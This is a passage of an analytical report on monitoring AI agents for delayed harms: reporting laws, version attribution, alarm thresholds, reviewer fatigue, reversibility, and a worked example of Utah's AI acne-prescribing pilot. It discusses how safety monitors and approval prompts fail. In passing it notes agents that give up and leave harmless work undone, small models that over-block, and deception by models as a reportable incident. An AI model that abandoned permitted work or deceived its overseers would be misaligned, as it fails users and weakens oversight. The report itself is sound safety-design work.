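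Neither clock starts when the harm occurs, so if an agent causes harm in January and the developer discovers it in October, a report in October can still be on time. Under New York's wording, the clock can start before the developer reaches a firm conclusion. It is unclear whether a high reporting odds ratio alone would be enough for a reasonable belief, so a cautious developer might settle this with its lawyers before the first signal appears.

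OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. If these laws had applied to the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August and to California by 27 August at the latest. But neither deadline would have applied during the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, and a report to an American state would not have warned the Australian agency.

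To estimate the effect of a reporting deadline that starts with the harm, Hashiguchi and colleagues recalculated when signals would have appeared if every late report had reached the FDA 15 days after the reaction began. The signal linking the diabetes drug exenatide to inflammation of the pancreas would have appeared within 5 months of the drug's release instead of after 33 to 44 months. This estimate is too optimistic, because 284 of the 328 reports arrived in the quarter of the FDA's first warning or later. Without the warning, many people might never have suspected the drug, and so could not have reported the reaction on time.

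Most slow harms would not count as critical safety incidents under SB 53. Apart from certain kinds of deception by a model, such an incident has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident" of a few listed kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. If an agent costs three million users $500 each over a year, the total is $1.5 billion, but it comes from millions of small events rather than a single incident. The law also requires reports only from companies that train the largest models, not from every company that uses an agent.

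Both laws require the state to set up a reporting channel for developers and the public, with the same four fields: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires a field for the model's version, when the person first used it, or how many people use it. Officials must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

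### When the model changes before the harm appears

In Hashiguchi and colleagues' study, drug reactions that were not on the label at release took 18 to 44 months to produce a signal. A developer that replaced its model every four months would make four to eleven replacements in that time.

Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months, and the first version causes a harm that takes about a year to appear. By then, users are on the fifth version, and most will name that one if asked. The developer may go back to version four, but this won't help, because version one caused the harm. Reports then decline as fewer of the first version's users are left who have yet to see the harm, and the developer may wrongly conclude that going back worked.

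If the delay varies a lot, the reports end up spread over several versions. In the earlier example, there were 1,000 reports on one agent, 30 of them about lost files. Suppose that these cover five versions with 200 reports each, and that only the first version causes extra losses:

| How staff assign reports | Version 1 | Each of versions 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| By the version that did the work | 22 of 200 (ROR 11.6) | 2 of 200 (ROR 0.95) |
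| By the version in use when the report arrives, if this spreads them evenly | 6 of 200 (ROR 2.9) | 6 of 200 (ROR 2.9) |

The cause is obvious if each report lists the right version. Otherwise, all five versions look equally bad, and the signal for the first is only a quarter as strong.

Operators can fix this by logging exposure, which means recording the agent's version with every run, as suggested earlier. The model's name is not precise enough, since GPT-4o kept its name when OpenAI changed the model's behaviour in April 2025. The log should contain the exact build, the instructions, the tools and the monitor's settings, because a change in any of them can cause or prevent a harm. An operator who gets the model from another company may have to ask for this information in the contract.

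Users shouldn't have to know which run caused a problem. The operator can put a run number on every email, file or setting that the agent changes, so that a person who reports a problem months later can copy the number into the report form. For harms that build up over many runs, the operator needs the user's whole history. Someone who used four versions of the agent in a year may have been harmed by one of them or by all four together, and the operator can tell which only by comparing many such histories.

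### Missing usage totals

Suppose agent X has 300 reports of a harm over 6 million runs, and agent Y has 100 over 500,000 runs. The rates are 50 and 200 reports per million runs, so Y may well be more dangerous. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) names this as a basic problem for incident monitoring, because without separate estimates of exposure, a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one.

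Public data don't solve this yet. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 public disclosures about agents but doesn't give the number of agents or runs they came from, so nobody can use it to calculate failure rates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index in which developers averaged only 15% for openness about how people use their models and the effects of that use. The report suggests that companies that host models could regularly publish figures for downloads, queries or users. This would also cover open models, whose developers often can't track use.

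To measure the rate of a delayed harm, the operator should group users by the month in which they were exposed, then divide each group's eventual cases by the number of users in that group. If a harm takes a year to appear, this month's cases come from people who used the agent a year ago. If use has quadrupled since then, dividing this month's cases by this month's users would make the harm appear to occur at a quarter of its true rate.

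### Duplicate reports

A single lost file can lead to duplicate reports through a customer's ticket, a developer's report and a newspaper article. If half of the 30 reports in the earlier example were duplicates, removing them would lower the odds ratio from 2.9 to 1.5, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.5, and there would be no signal. In the betting test, each duplicate from an accounting firm multiplies the score by 1.8, so five copies of one report would multiply it by almost 19.

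*The Agent Incident Registry* uses written rules for merging reports, keeps the source of each one and marks missing details as unknown. It also separates demonstrated weaknesses from actual harm. Operators should make the same separation, because a researcher's demonstration that an agent could delete a file doesn't show that any file was lost.

Merging too many reports is also a danger, perhaps a greater one for agents than for drugs. One faulty update can delete the same kind of file for a thousand customers on the same afternoon, and their reports may be almost identical. A program that merges reports with similar wording would count those thousand harms as one. Comparing run numbers avoids both mistakes, because each event usually has its own run number.

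## Choosing alarm thresholds and responses for distant risks

Once an operator knows which delayed harms to expect, the monitor needs an alarm threshold and a response for when a score exceeds it. Both are harder to choose for distant harms. Forecasts of these harms are less reliable, but there is more time to correct problems, so stopping the agent is often not the best response.

### Why a longer lookahead can make alarms less useful

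The share of alarms that are correct depends on both how common the harm is and how accurate the monitor is. Suppose an operator tries two lookaheads on the same 100,000 actions. Within the short one, 0.1% of actions lead to harm, and the monitor flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Within the long one, 0.3% of actions lead to harm, but the harms are harder to predict, so the monitor flags only 70% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

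| | Short lookahead | Long lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 210 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,970 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 2% |

The long lookahead catches 115 more harmful actions, but each of these costs 78 extra false alarms.

Published results can hide this problem because failures are much more common in test data than in ordinary work. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs had failed, and about 98% of a detector's alarms were correct. The detector caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of successful runs. For a failure rate π, the share of correct alarms is

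0.63π / (0.63π + 0.10(1 − π))

which is 25% if one run in twenty fails and 6% if one in a hundred does.

### When stopping an action is worth the cost

Even if most alarms are false, it can make sense to act on them. Let p be the probability that an action leads to harm, C the cost of stopping a harmless action, and L the loss that the operator avoids by stopping a harmful one. Stopping pays off on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

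p > C / (C + L)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it in terms of the benefit and harm of treatment.

If a needless stop costs $50 and the harm would cost $100,000, the threshold is 50 / 100,050, or about 0.05%, so an alarm with a 2% chance of being correct is well worth acting on. But if someone can later undo the action for $500, stopping it now saves only $500, and the threshold rises to 50 / 550, or about 9%. The long lookahead's alarms then no longer justify a stop, and the short lookahead's alarms, at 8.7%, are slightly below the threshold.

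The higher threshold depends on someone noticing the problem and undoing it in time. If this fails once in ten cases, waiting costs an average of 0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,450, and the threshold drops to 0.5%. If it fails once in a hundred, the threshold is 3%. An operator who wants to rely on undoing problems should therefore test how often that works.

The rule also needs p to be a real probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. Using a monitor's risk score as p can cause this mistake if the score is higher for worse harms. Before using such a score as p, the operator should use past records to check how often actions with a given score led to harm.

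Reducing C, the cost of a false alarm, can be easier than improving the forecast. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the coding agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry instead of the loss of the whole session. If a retry costs $1, the threshold for the action that someone can undo for $500 falls from 9% to 0.2%. Ending the run costs much more. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, stopping every flagged run reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, while handing those runs over avoided the loss. Agents sometimes stop working even when they get an explanation. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers found that 55 of 300 guarded runs left harmless work undone, and the paper identifies giving up too early as the main remaining problem.

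### The last chance to prevent harm cheaply

In the backup example, anyone with access can restore the retention setting in a minute, as long as they do it before the storage service deletes the old copies on day 14. Before the change runs, the monitor therefore only has to establish that the setting will still be reversible at the next check, say on day 7. It doesn't need to predict the accountant's request on day 70. Whoever does the day 7 check can ask the accountant which old files she needs, though asking people such questions before every action would be impractical.

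A monitor generally needs to look ahead only as far as the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm without much loss. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of agents, treating a group as reversible while its supervisor has at least one authorised intervention that would make a specified harm rare and still preserve a minimum of useful service. If the agents dispatch lorries, such an intervention could keep the lorries out of a closed region while deliveries continue elsewhere. A monitor built on this idea would raise an alarm when the last such intervention was about to become unavailable, even if the harm was still far off.

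For some actions, the last cheap moment comes before they run. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

- a full record of the earlier state exists
- the person or program responsible can restore it without anyone else's help
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email to a customer fails the last condition as soon as it arrives, even if the harm from it is a year away.

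Undoing an action can also become harder without anyone noticing. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they recovered its original contents but erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the two versions worked if the colleague had changed a different paragraph, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits. An agent's action may therefore be easy to undo only until other people start to build on its work.

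The reversibility of an action is not always obvious. Waghmare and Sufi's register sorts 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. When one of them later reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with the register on 75 of 148 tools and rated 67 as harder to undo. He had seen suggested answers, so the figures don't measure accuracy, but they are a reason to test an undo procedure before relying on it.

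An operator can also extend the time during which an agent's action is easy to undo. The system in *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy of a file, setting or database before the agent overwrites or deletes it. Restoring these copies can't reverse effects outside the system, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

### Alarms that people stop reading

With a loss of $100,000 and a stopping cost of $50, the stopping rule has the operator send all 100,000 actions to a person, which defeats the purpose of the monitor. The long-lookahead monitor lets 89,820 actions pass, of which 90 are harmful. That is 0.1%, twice the 0.05% threshold, so the operator should stop those actions too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports the same problem with a guard for coding agents. With a missed catastrophe weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with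 the lowest total loss sent almost everything to a reviewer.

The calculation is wrong because it assumes that reviewers handle the last alarm as easily and carefully as the first. If a reviewer spends four minutes on each alarm, the short lookahead in the example requires 73 hours of work and the long one 679. Reviewers facing such a queue start to approve requests without reading them, which is known as alarm fatigue or approval fatigue.

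Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which each session included one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But ordinary users also approve 97% of permission prompts, while they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans may need more changes, but people may also pay more attention to one question about a whole task than to many questions about its parts.

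Some users stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Clinicians in hospitals similarly override a median of 87% of alerts about drug interactions, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. One medical centre's system showed an average of 48 alerts per admission, and the centre later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. It withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

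More review can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent only 72% of the actions. These figures follow from the fatigue Turan assumed, and nobody has measured the best share of actions to send to real reviewers. An operator can measure fatigue by planting test alarms, as Anthropic did, and comparing the results from early and late in a shift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people approve work they benefit from.

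### Matching the response to the harm

A monitor that can only pass or block has to treat a doubtful forecast as either nothing or an emergency. With more responses to choose from, it can take account of how distant the harm is and how long someone can still prevent it:

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm would follow at once, and the evidence is strong | Block | An email would take a client's file to the wrong person |
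| Harm may follow soon, and a person could settle the doubt | Hold for a person | An agent wants to pay a new supplier an unusually large sum |
| Harm is distant, and someone can undo the action cheaply until a known date | Allow, with a scheduled check | An agent shortens backup retention |
| Each act is harmless, but the acts add up | Cap total exposure | An agent keeps granting permissions to one account |
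| Nobody can undo the action, and the stakes are high | Require approval, whatever the forecast | An agent wants to delete the only copy of a database |

Before holding an action, the monitor can sometimes look for the missing information. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) compares the expected loss from acting with the loss from not acting, and accounts for whether a further check would be worthwhile. If an agent is about to delete a file, a quick search for a second copy may be enough to decide whether to hold the deletion.

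A response that nobody has to act on may achieve very little. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that a program at a Shanghai hospital had flagged. The hospital did not issue 1% of the prescriptions when the program only showed a reminder, 54% when doctors had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 97% when they had to revise it. The hospital did not assign the three levels at random, so the kinds of error involved may explain part of the difference. Still, doctors went ahead after almost all of the 52,146 reminders.

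People could easily ignore a scheduled check, so it needs a date, a person responsible for it, and a default action if that person does nothing. For the backups, the system could restore the old retention period on day 10 unless someone has confirmed the new one.

Operators also need to keep the list of actions that always require approval short. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs with a gate that requires approval before any action in their three less reversible classes. The gate would have produced 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore did not reduce the number of requests. To reduce it, an operator would also have to exclude low-stakes actions.

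### Calibrating thresholds on safe runs

Operators usually have too few harmful runs to set a threshold from, but plenty of safe ones. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds by recording the highest score in each safe run and sorting these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of safe runs and α is the share of safe runs in which the operator will accept an alarm. With 99 runs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. A new safe run is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions relative to the old ones, so it has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. An α of 1% requires at least 99 runs. DreamGuard uses a smaller α for blocking an action than for holding it.

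The method uses the highest score in each run because a long run has many chances to set off a false alarm. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of individual tool calls flagged at least one call in 59% of runs. For the same reason, the runs used for calibration should be about as long as those in real use.

A threshold can become outdated quickly. DreamGuard's thresholds produced false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs on the kind of data used to set them, but in 29.4% on AgentDojo. When *CURA* applied its threshold to a different model's runs, the false alarm rate tripled. Operators should therefore recalibrate their thresholds whenever the agent changes.

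When harms are delayed, an agent may change before follow-up confirms that its runs were safe. If the harm is rare, a provisional alarm threshold based on recent runs is usually good enough to use without waiting for follow-up. If 3 runs in 1,000 later turn out to be harmful, they can shift the threshold by only about three positions in the ranking of runs by monitor score. This method controls only false alarms. To estimate how many harms the monitor would miss, the operator has to replay past incidents.

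### Whether distant forecasts justify stopping work

Some evidence suggests that distant forecasts are too unreliable to justify stopping useful work. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested how well models predict a run's failure while it is in progress. Four large general-purpose models raised false alarms in 43% to 86% of safe runs. A smaller model trained for the task did so in only 2.4%, but nobody has comparable training data for harms that appear months later. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of alarms from widely used monitors came from safe runs. That share would be higher in ordinary work, where harm is rarer. The over-blocking by small models in SafePred's tests also suggests that such forecasts are unreliable.

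The opposing argument is that waiting for clear evidence can lose the chance to prevent the harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a theoretical result that neither review nor the ability to undo actions can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which uses people's judgments of repair plans to guide how agents repair damage, acknowledges that some damage is irreversible. It also warns that good repair tools might tempt developers to neglect checks before an action runs.

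The disagreement is largely about whether better evidence will arrive while the harm is still easy to prevent. For changes to backups, billing settings or permissions, it usually will if someone looks, so the case against stopping work because of a distant forecast applies to them. The case against waiting is stronger for a leak of personal data or the deletion of an only copy, because better evidence won't arrive in time.

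But it's possible to act early without trusting distant forecasts. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prevention means taking away the agent's ability to cause the harm. That doesn't require a forecast of when the harm would come, and neither does a rule that a person must approve every deletion of an only copy. Forecasts are most useful for actions that are hard to undo but too common for a person to approve one by one. In the example with the long lookahead, 2% of the flagged actions were harmful, compared with 0.3% of all actions. A reviewer who can check only 500 actions would find about ten harmful ones among the flagged actions, but only one or two in a random sample.

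Partnership on AI proposes three criteria for deciding how much real-time checking an agent needs, and they fit the stopping rule well. The first two are the stakes, which determine how large the loss could be, and reversibility, which determines how much of that loss someone could still avoid later. The third is the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that remembers earlier sessions, plans far ahead and combines tools freely can turn an early mistake into harm in more ways, so its operator should check it more often. An agent that arranges meetings with a fixed set of tools may need only an immediate check.

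Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, complain that companies decide what to monitor by engineering budget instead of risk. They also discuss the objection that limiting what agents can do would be better than watching them, and reply that limits work only against failures someone has predicted. A scheduled check has the same weakness, since it can reveal a wrong retention setting only if someone thought to put that setting on the list.

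## Worked example: an AI that issues prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Until then, Utah had not let an AI issue a patient's first prescription (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The drugs act over weeks or months, and physicians check the AI's work less closely as more patients join. The pilot is therefore a good case for working through the whole procedure, from listing the harms to choosing a response.

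### How the pilot works

According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients, who must be at least 18, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. Within 10 to 15 minutes, they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the AI handles only drugs applied to the skin and passes all others to the company's clinicians.

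ABC News gives these stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues the prescription, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone later | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

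To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Accounts differ on whether the 500 patients include the first 100. The calculations below assume they do.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. The company must have a plan for monitoring "both identified and potential risks", and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

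### Three harms and when they appear

The usual topical treatments for acne are benzoyl peroxide, antibiotics such as clindamycin, and retinoids (relatives of vitamin A) such as adapalene, tretinoin and tazarotene. University of Utah Health Plans, an insurer, lists all of these on its form for acne drugs. In this example, the AI can prescribe any of them.

Skin irritation comes first. Retinoids and benzoyl peroxide can make the skin red, dry and sore within days, and according to the US label for adapalene gel, this is most likely in the first two to four weeks. One prescription is enough to cause irritation, which usually fades when the patient stops the treatment. The patient notices it at once, so the detection lag depends on when the company asks. KSL reports that patients have weekly check-ins, so the company should learn of most cases within seven days.

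Harm from a treatment that is unsuitable in pregnancy can take much longer to discover. US labels for tazarotene rule out its use in pregnancy because retinoids may harm a fetus. The risk from a cream is probably small, since little of it reaches the blood. But any damage could happen in the first weeks, before the patient knows she is pregnant, and a doctor might not find it until a scan months later or the birth.

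The unsuitable prescription is easier to find than the harm, because someone only has to know that the patient is pregnant. Patients don't always mention a pregnancy, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists a recent one among the facts in a health record that a patient may not volunteer. Even a truthful answer can become outdated, since a patient who isn't pregnant when she fills in the questionnaire may conceive six weeks later, while she still has the tube.

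Antibiotic resistance builds up across patients. Each course kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones, which can spread to people who never used the app. Suppose ten patients join a day and 40% of them get an antibiotic for 12 weeks. In a year, the AI would prescribe 1,460 courses, or 17,520 weeks of antibiotic use. If dermatologists would have given an antibiotic to only 30% of the same patients, 365 of those courses are extra. A physician reviewing the prescriptions one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

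### What 500 patients without an event can rule out

Suppose that none of the pilot's first 500 patients has a particular harm. The true rate could still be above zero. If each patient has a probability p of the harm, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with no events is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to

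p = 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 500 patients it gives 0.6%, and for the 100 patients of the first stage it gives 3%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would be absent from a group of 500 about 61% of the time, so the pilot could easily pass its safety targets with such a harm undetected.

The rule applies only to patients whose outcomes are known. Nolla's patients pay a monthly subscription, and a patient with a sore face may cancel it without reporting the soreness. If 150 of the 500 stop answering the check-ins, the limit is 0.9% and covers only the 350 who remain.

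The limit is also much higher for any single drug. If 25 of the 500 patients get tazarotene and none has an event, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions handles this better. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians there review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI may renew drugs in that class on its own, which gives a limit of 1.2% per class if no events occur.

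Only pregnancies can provide evidence about harm to a fetus. If 300 of the patients could become pregnant and 4% of them conceive during treatment, the pilot will include 12 pregnancies. Twelve healthy babies would be compatible with a rate of harm of up to 22%. One baby with a birth defect would be weak evidence of harm, because US drug labels put the background rate of major birth defects at 2% to 4%. A pilot of this size can measure how often the AI prescribes an unsuitable drug to a pregnant patient, but not how often that leads to harm.

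The pilot's targets need similar care. In clinical trials, a serious adverse event counts whatever its cause. If one adult in 100 goes into hospital for an unrelated reason within two months, 500 patients would have about five such events, and the pilot could rarely advance. The company presumably means events that the treatment may have caused, so whether the pilot meets its targets depends heavily on who makes that judgment and what risk window they use.

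The 95% target also treats all disagreements alike. The AI would pass even if physicians rejected 25 of 500 prescriptions. If 20 of the 500 patients were pregnant and the AI chose wrongly for every one of them, the agreement rate could still be 96%.

### When patients join faster than harms appear

At ten new patients a day, the 500th joins on day 50. If the company counted patients and ignored the minimum lengths of the stages, it could loosen its oversight that day. Most of the patients would have joined only recently:

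| Follow-up completed by day 50 | Patients | Highest rate compatible with no events |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 430 | 0.7% |
| 30 days | 200 | 1.5% |
| 45 days | 50 | 6% |
| 60 days | 0 | No limit |

The count is good evidence about irritation in the first week, but it is no evidence about a harm that takes 60 days to appear, because even the first patient has not used the treatment for that long.

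The problem is worse for a popular app. At two new patients a day, the 500th would join on day 250, and by then 380 patients would have completed 60 days, so the same count would give a limit of 0.8% for the 60-day harm. A rule based on the number of patients gives the least follow-up to the fastest-growing system, which could also harm the most people.

The minimum stage lengths in Nolla's plan help only partly. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, so stage three can't begin before 28 December 2026. But stage two can be as short as eight weeks (56 days). If it ends then, nobody who got a prescription from the AI without prior approval will have completed 60 days, so all the 60-day data will come from the first 100 patients, whose prescriptions two physicians had approved. Extending stage two by five days would let the first few patients without prior approval reach 60 days, and extending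 it by two months would let all of them do so.

### Loosening oversight by completed follow-up

Drug regulators count patients by how long they have taken the drug. *Population Exposure* (ICH E1), the guideline for long-term medicines mentioned at the start, sets minimums of 300 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. It also calls for larger or longer studies when there is reason to expect late harms. The guideline covers new drugs, so applying it to an AI that prescribes existing drugs is an inference, and the numbers may differ. The form of the rule is still useful because it makes each increase in use depend on follow-up that patients have completed.

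With ten new patients a day and no pause between stages, the possible rules work out as follows:

| Condition for loosening oversight | Earliest day | What no events would then rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients have joined | 50 | Nothing about a harm that takes 60 days |
| 500 patients have completed 60 days | 110 | A rate above 0.6% within 60 days |
| 300 patients have completed six months | 213 | A rate above 1% within six months |
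| 100 patients have completed a year | 375 | A rate above 3% within a year |

The last condition can't be met within the agreement, which ends after a year unless the state extends it.

Waiting until day 110 would take fairly little extra work. Another 600 patients would join between day 50 and day 110. At five minutes each, physicians would need 50 hours to review all of them, compared with five hours for a 10% sample. Patients would not have to wait for these reviews, because in stage two the AI issues the prescription before the review.

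However, those extra reviews would not reveal a harm that has yet to appear. The main benefit of waiting is that the AI treats fewer people in the meantime. Suppose the company responds to looser oversight by advertising, and new patients rise from 10 to 100 a day on day 50. By day 110, 6,500 people will have joined, compared with 1,100 if the company has to hold its intake at 10 a day until then. A follow-up condition should therefore apply to growth as well as to review.

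Physicians can already judge on day 50 whether the AI chooses sensible creams, so the company could stop reviewing simple benzoyl peroxide prescriptions then. But it could keep reviewing every retinoid prescription for patients who might become pregnant until it has more follow-up data. This would save most of the physicians' time without assuming that a short record rules out delayed harms.

The state already collects some of the necessary information. KSL quotes Zach Boyd, director of the AI policy office, as saying that the company's monthly reports cover the number of patients and any outcomes observed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* also calls on companies to publish every quarter a pilot's current phase and the dates of any phase changes. If the reports also gave the number of patients who had completed 30, 60 and 180 days, and the number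 lost, anyone could work out the limits in the tables above.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a 24 November draft of Utah's proposed law, which instead sorts clinical AI by whether a clinician reviews its output before the AI acts. Stage two of the acne pilot would probably count as "directive", because the AI acts first under a written protocol, and stage three as "integrated autonomous". Each stage's class would be the same whether its patients had been followed for one day or one year.

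### The case for the pilot's design

Nolla's plan is easier to defend if the main danger is that the AI picks the wrong treatment. The treatments are old, and the company calls acne "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". A physician can often recognise a poor choice the same day, so for such errors the number of prescriptions reviewed matters more than how many days have passed. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Such tests can uncover wrong choices, but they cannot replace checking what the treatment later did to the patient.

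The narrow treatment list probably does more for safety than any of the reviews. It excludes drugs that patients swallow, which prevents the worst forms of two slow harms. The AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that often causes severe birth defects, or antibiotic tablets, which can promote resistance in bacteria throughout the body and not just on the skin. The AI also treats only adults and sends severe cases to doctors, which further narrows the range of possible harms.

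Making people wait for treatment also has downsides. Boyd points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers in Utah. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer simple acne cases have more time for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Weekly check-ins may well be closer follow-up than many acne patients get from a doctor, so the pilot could be safer than ordinary care with respect to irritation.

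Some experts want more evidence before an AI prescribes alone. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and others, commenting on Utah's earlier renewal pilot, did not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but wanted standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Doctors train for years, but they too may work unsupervised without first following 500 patients for 60 days. The stronger reason to require this of an AI is that a prescribing error repeated by an app can affect everyone who downloads it, rather than the patients of one practice.

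The design works well for irritation and obvious prescribing errors. It works less well for pregnancy, because a patient may become pregnant after the prescription is issued, and for antibiotic resistance, which reviewing individual patients cannot measure.

### Settings for each harm

In the table, "pilot" marks what the public accounts of the pilot describe, and "proposal" marks what this example would add.

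| Harm | Lookahead | Lookback | Follow-up | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin irritation | Four weeks (proposal) | Medical history (pilot); other skin products in use (proposal) | Weekly check-ins (pilot), for at least four weeks even if the patient cancels (proposal) | Allow the prescription (proposal); pass the patient to a clinician if results are poor (pilot) |
| Treatment unsuitable in pregnancy | Until the patient would finish the supply (proposal) | Health records for the past year (proposal) | A pregnancy question at every check-in, and contact until the birth if the answer is yes (proposal) | Take tazarotene off the list; hold other retinoids for a clinician if the patient is pregnant or trying to conceive (proposal) |
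| Antibiotic resistance | None for a single prescription (proposal) | The patient's earlier courses, and all courses from the AI in the past year (proposal) | A yearly comparison with dermatologists' prescribing and with laboratory data on resistance (proposal) | Always add benzoyl peroxide, stop after 12 weeks and cap the share of patients who get an antibiotic (proposal) |

For pregnancy, the lookahead can be much shorter than the latency, because the monitor only has to check whether the patient is pregnant or might become pregnant before the tube is empty, and check again before each new supply. The stopping rule supports a hold even when the risk is tiny, because a needless hold requires little more than a message to a clinician or a switch to another cream.

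Sampling would be a poor replacement for that question. Suppose 300 patients join each month in stage three and three of them get a drug that is unsuitable in pregnancy. A random 10% sample has a 27% chance of including at least one such patient in a given month, and a 61% chance over three months. The reviewer would also need to know about the pregnancy to recognise the mistake. The physicians' review of every reported side effect wouldn't reliably catch it either, since an early pregnancy is not a side effect and the patient may feel well.

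Following pregnancies to birth would take the company past the end of its agreement. A patient who joins and conceives in the pilot's last month would give birth about nine months after the pilot ends. The state could make this follow-up a condition of any extension, and name someone to do it if the company closes or leaves Utah.

The one-year lookback for antibiotics is a guess. Ideally, older courses would count for less in a weighted exposure total, declining at the rate resistant bacteria disappear, but that rate probably differs between patients, so it is simpler to count every course in full for a year. The cap could start at the share of similar patients that dermatologists treat with an antibiotic. The agreement lets the company share de-identified data with the state and state-vetted auditors, so if the state approves more prescribing systems, it could add up antibiotic use across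 them.

These settings fit the present treatment list but would not carry over to a longer one. KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control and that Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. Pills containing oestrogen cause blood clots in roughly one user in 1,000 a year or fewer, so a group of 500 users would probably have none in its first year. Before adding the pill, the company would have to list clots as a new harm and start a new count of completed follow-up, even if its record with acne creams was good.
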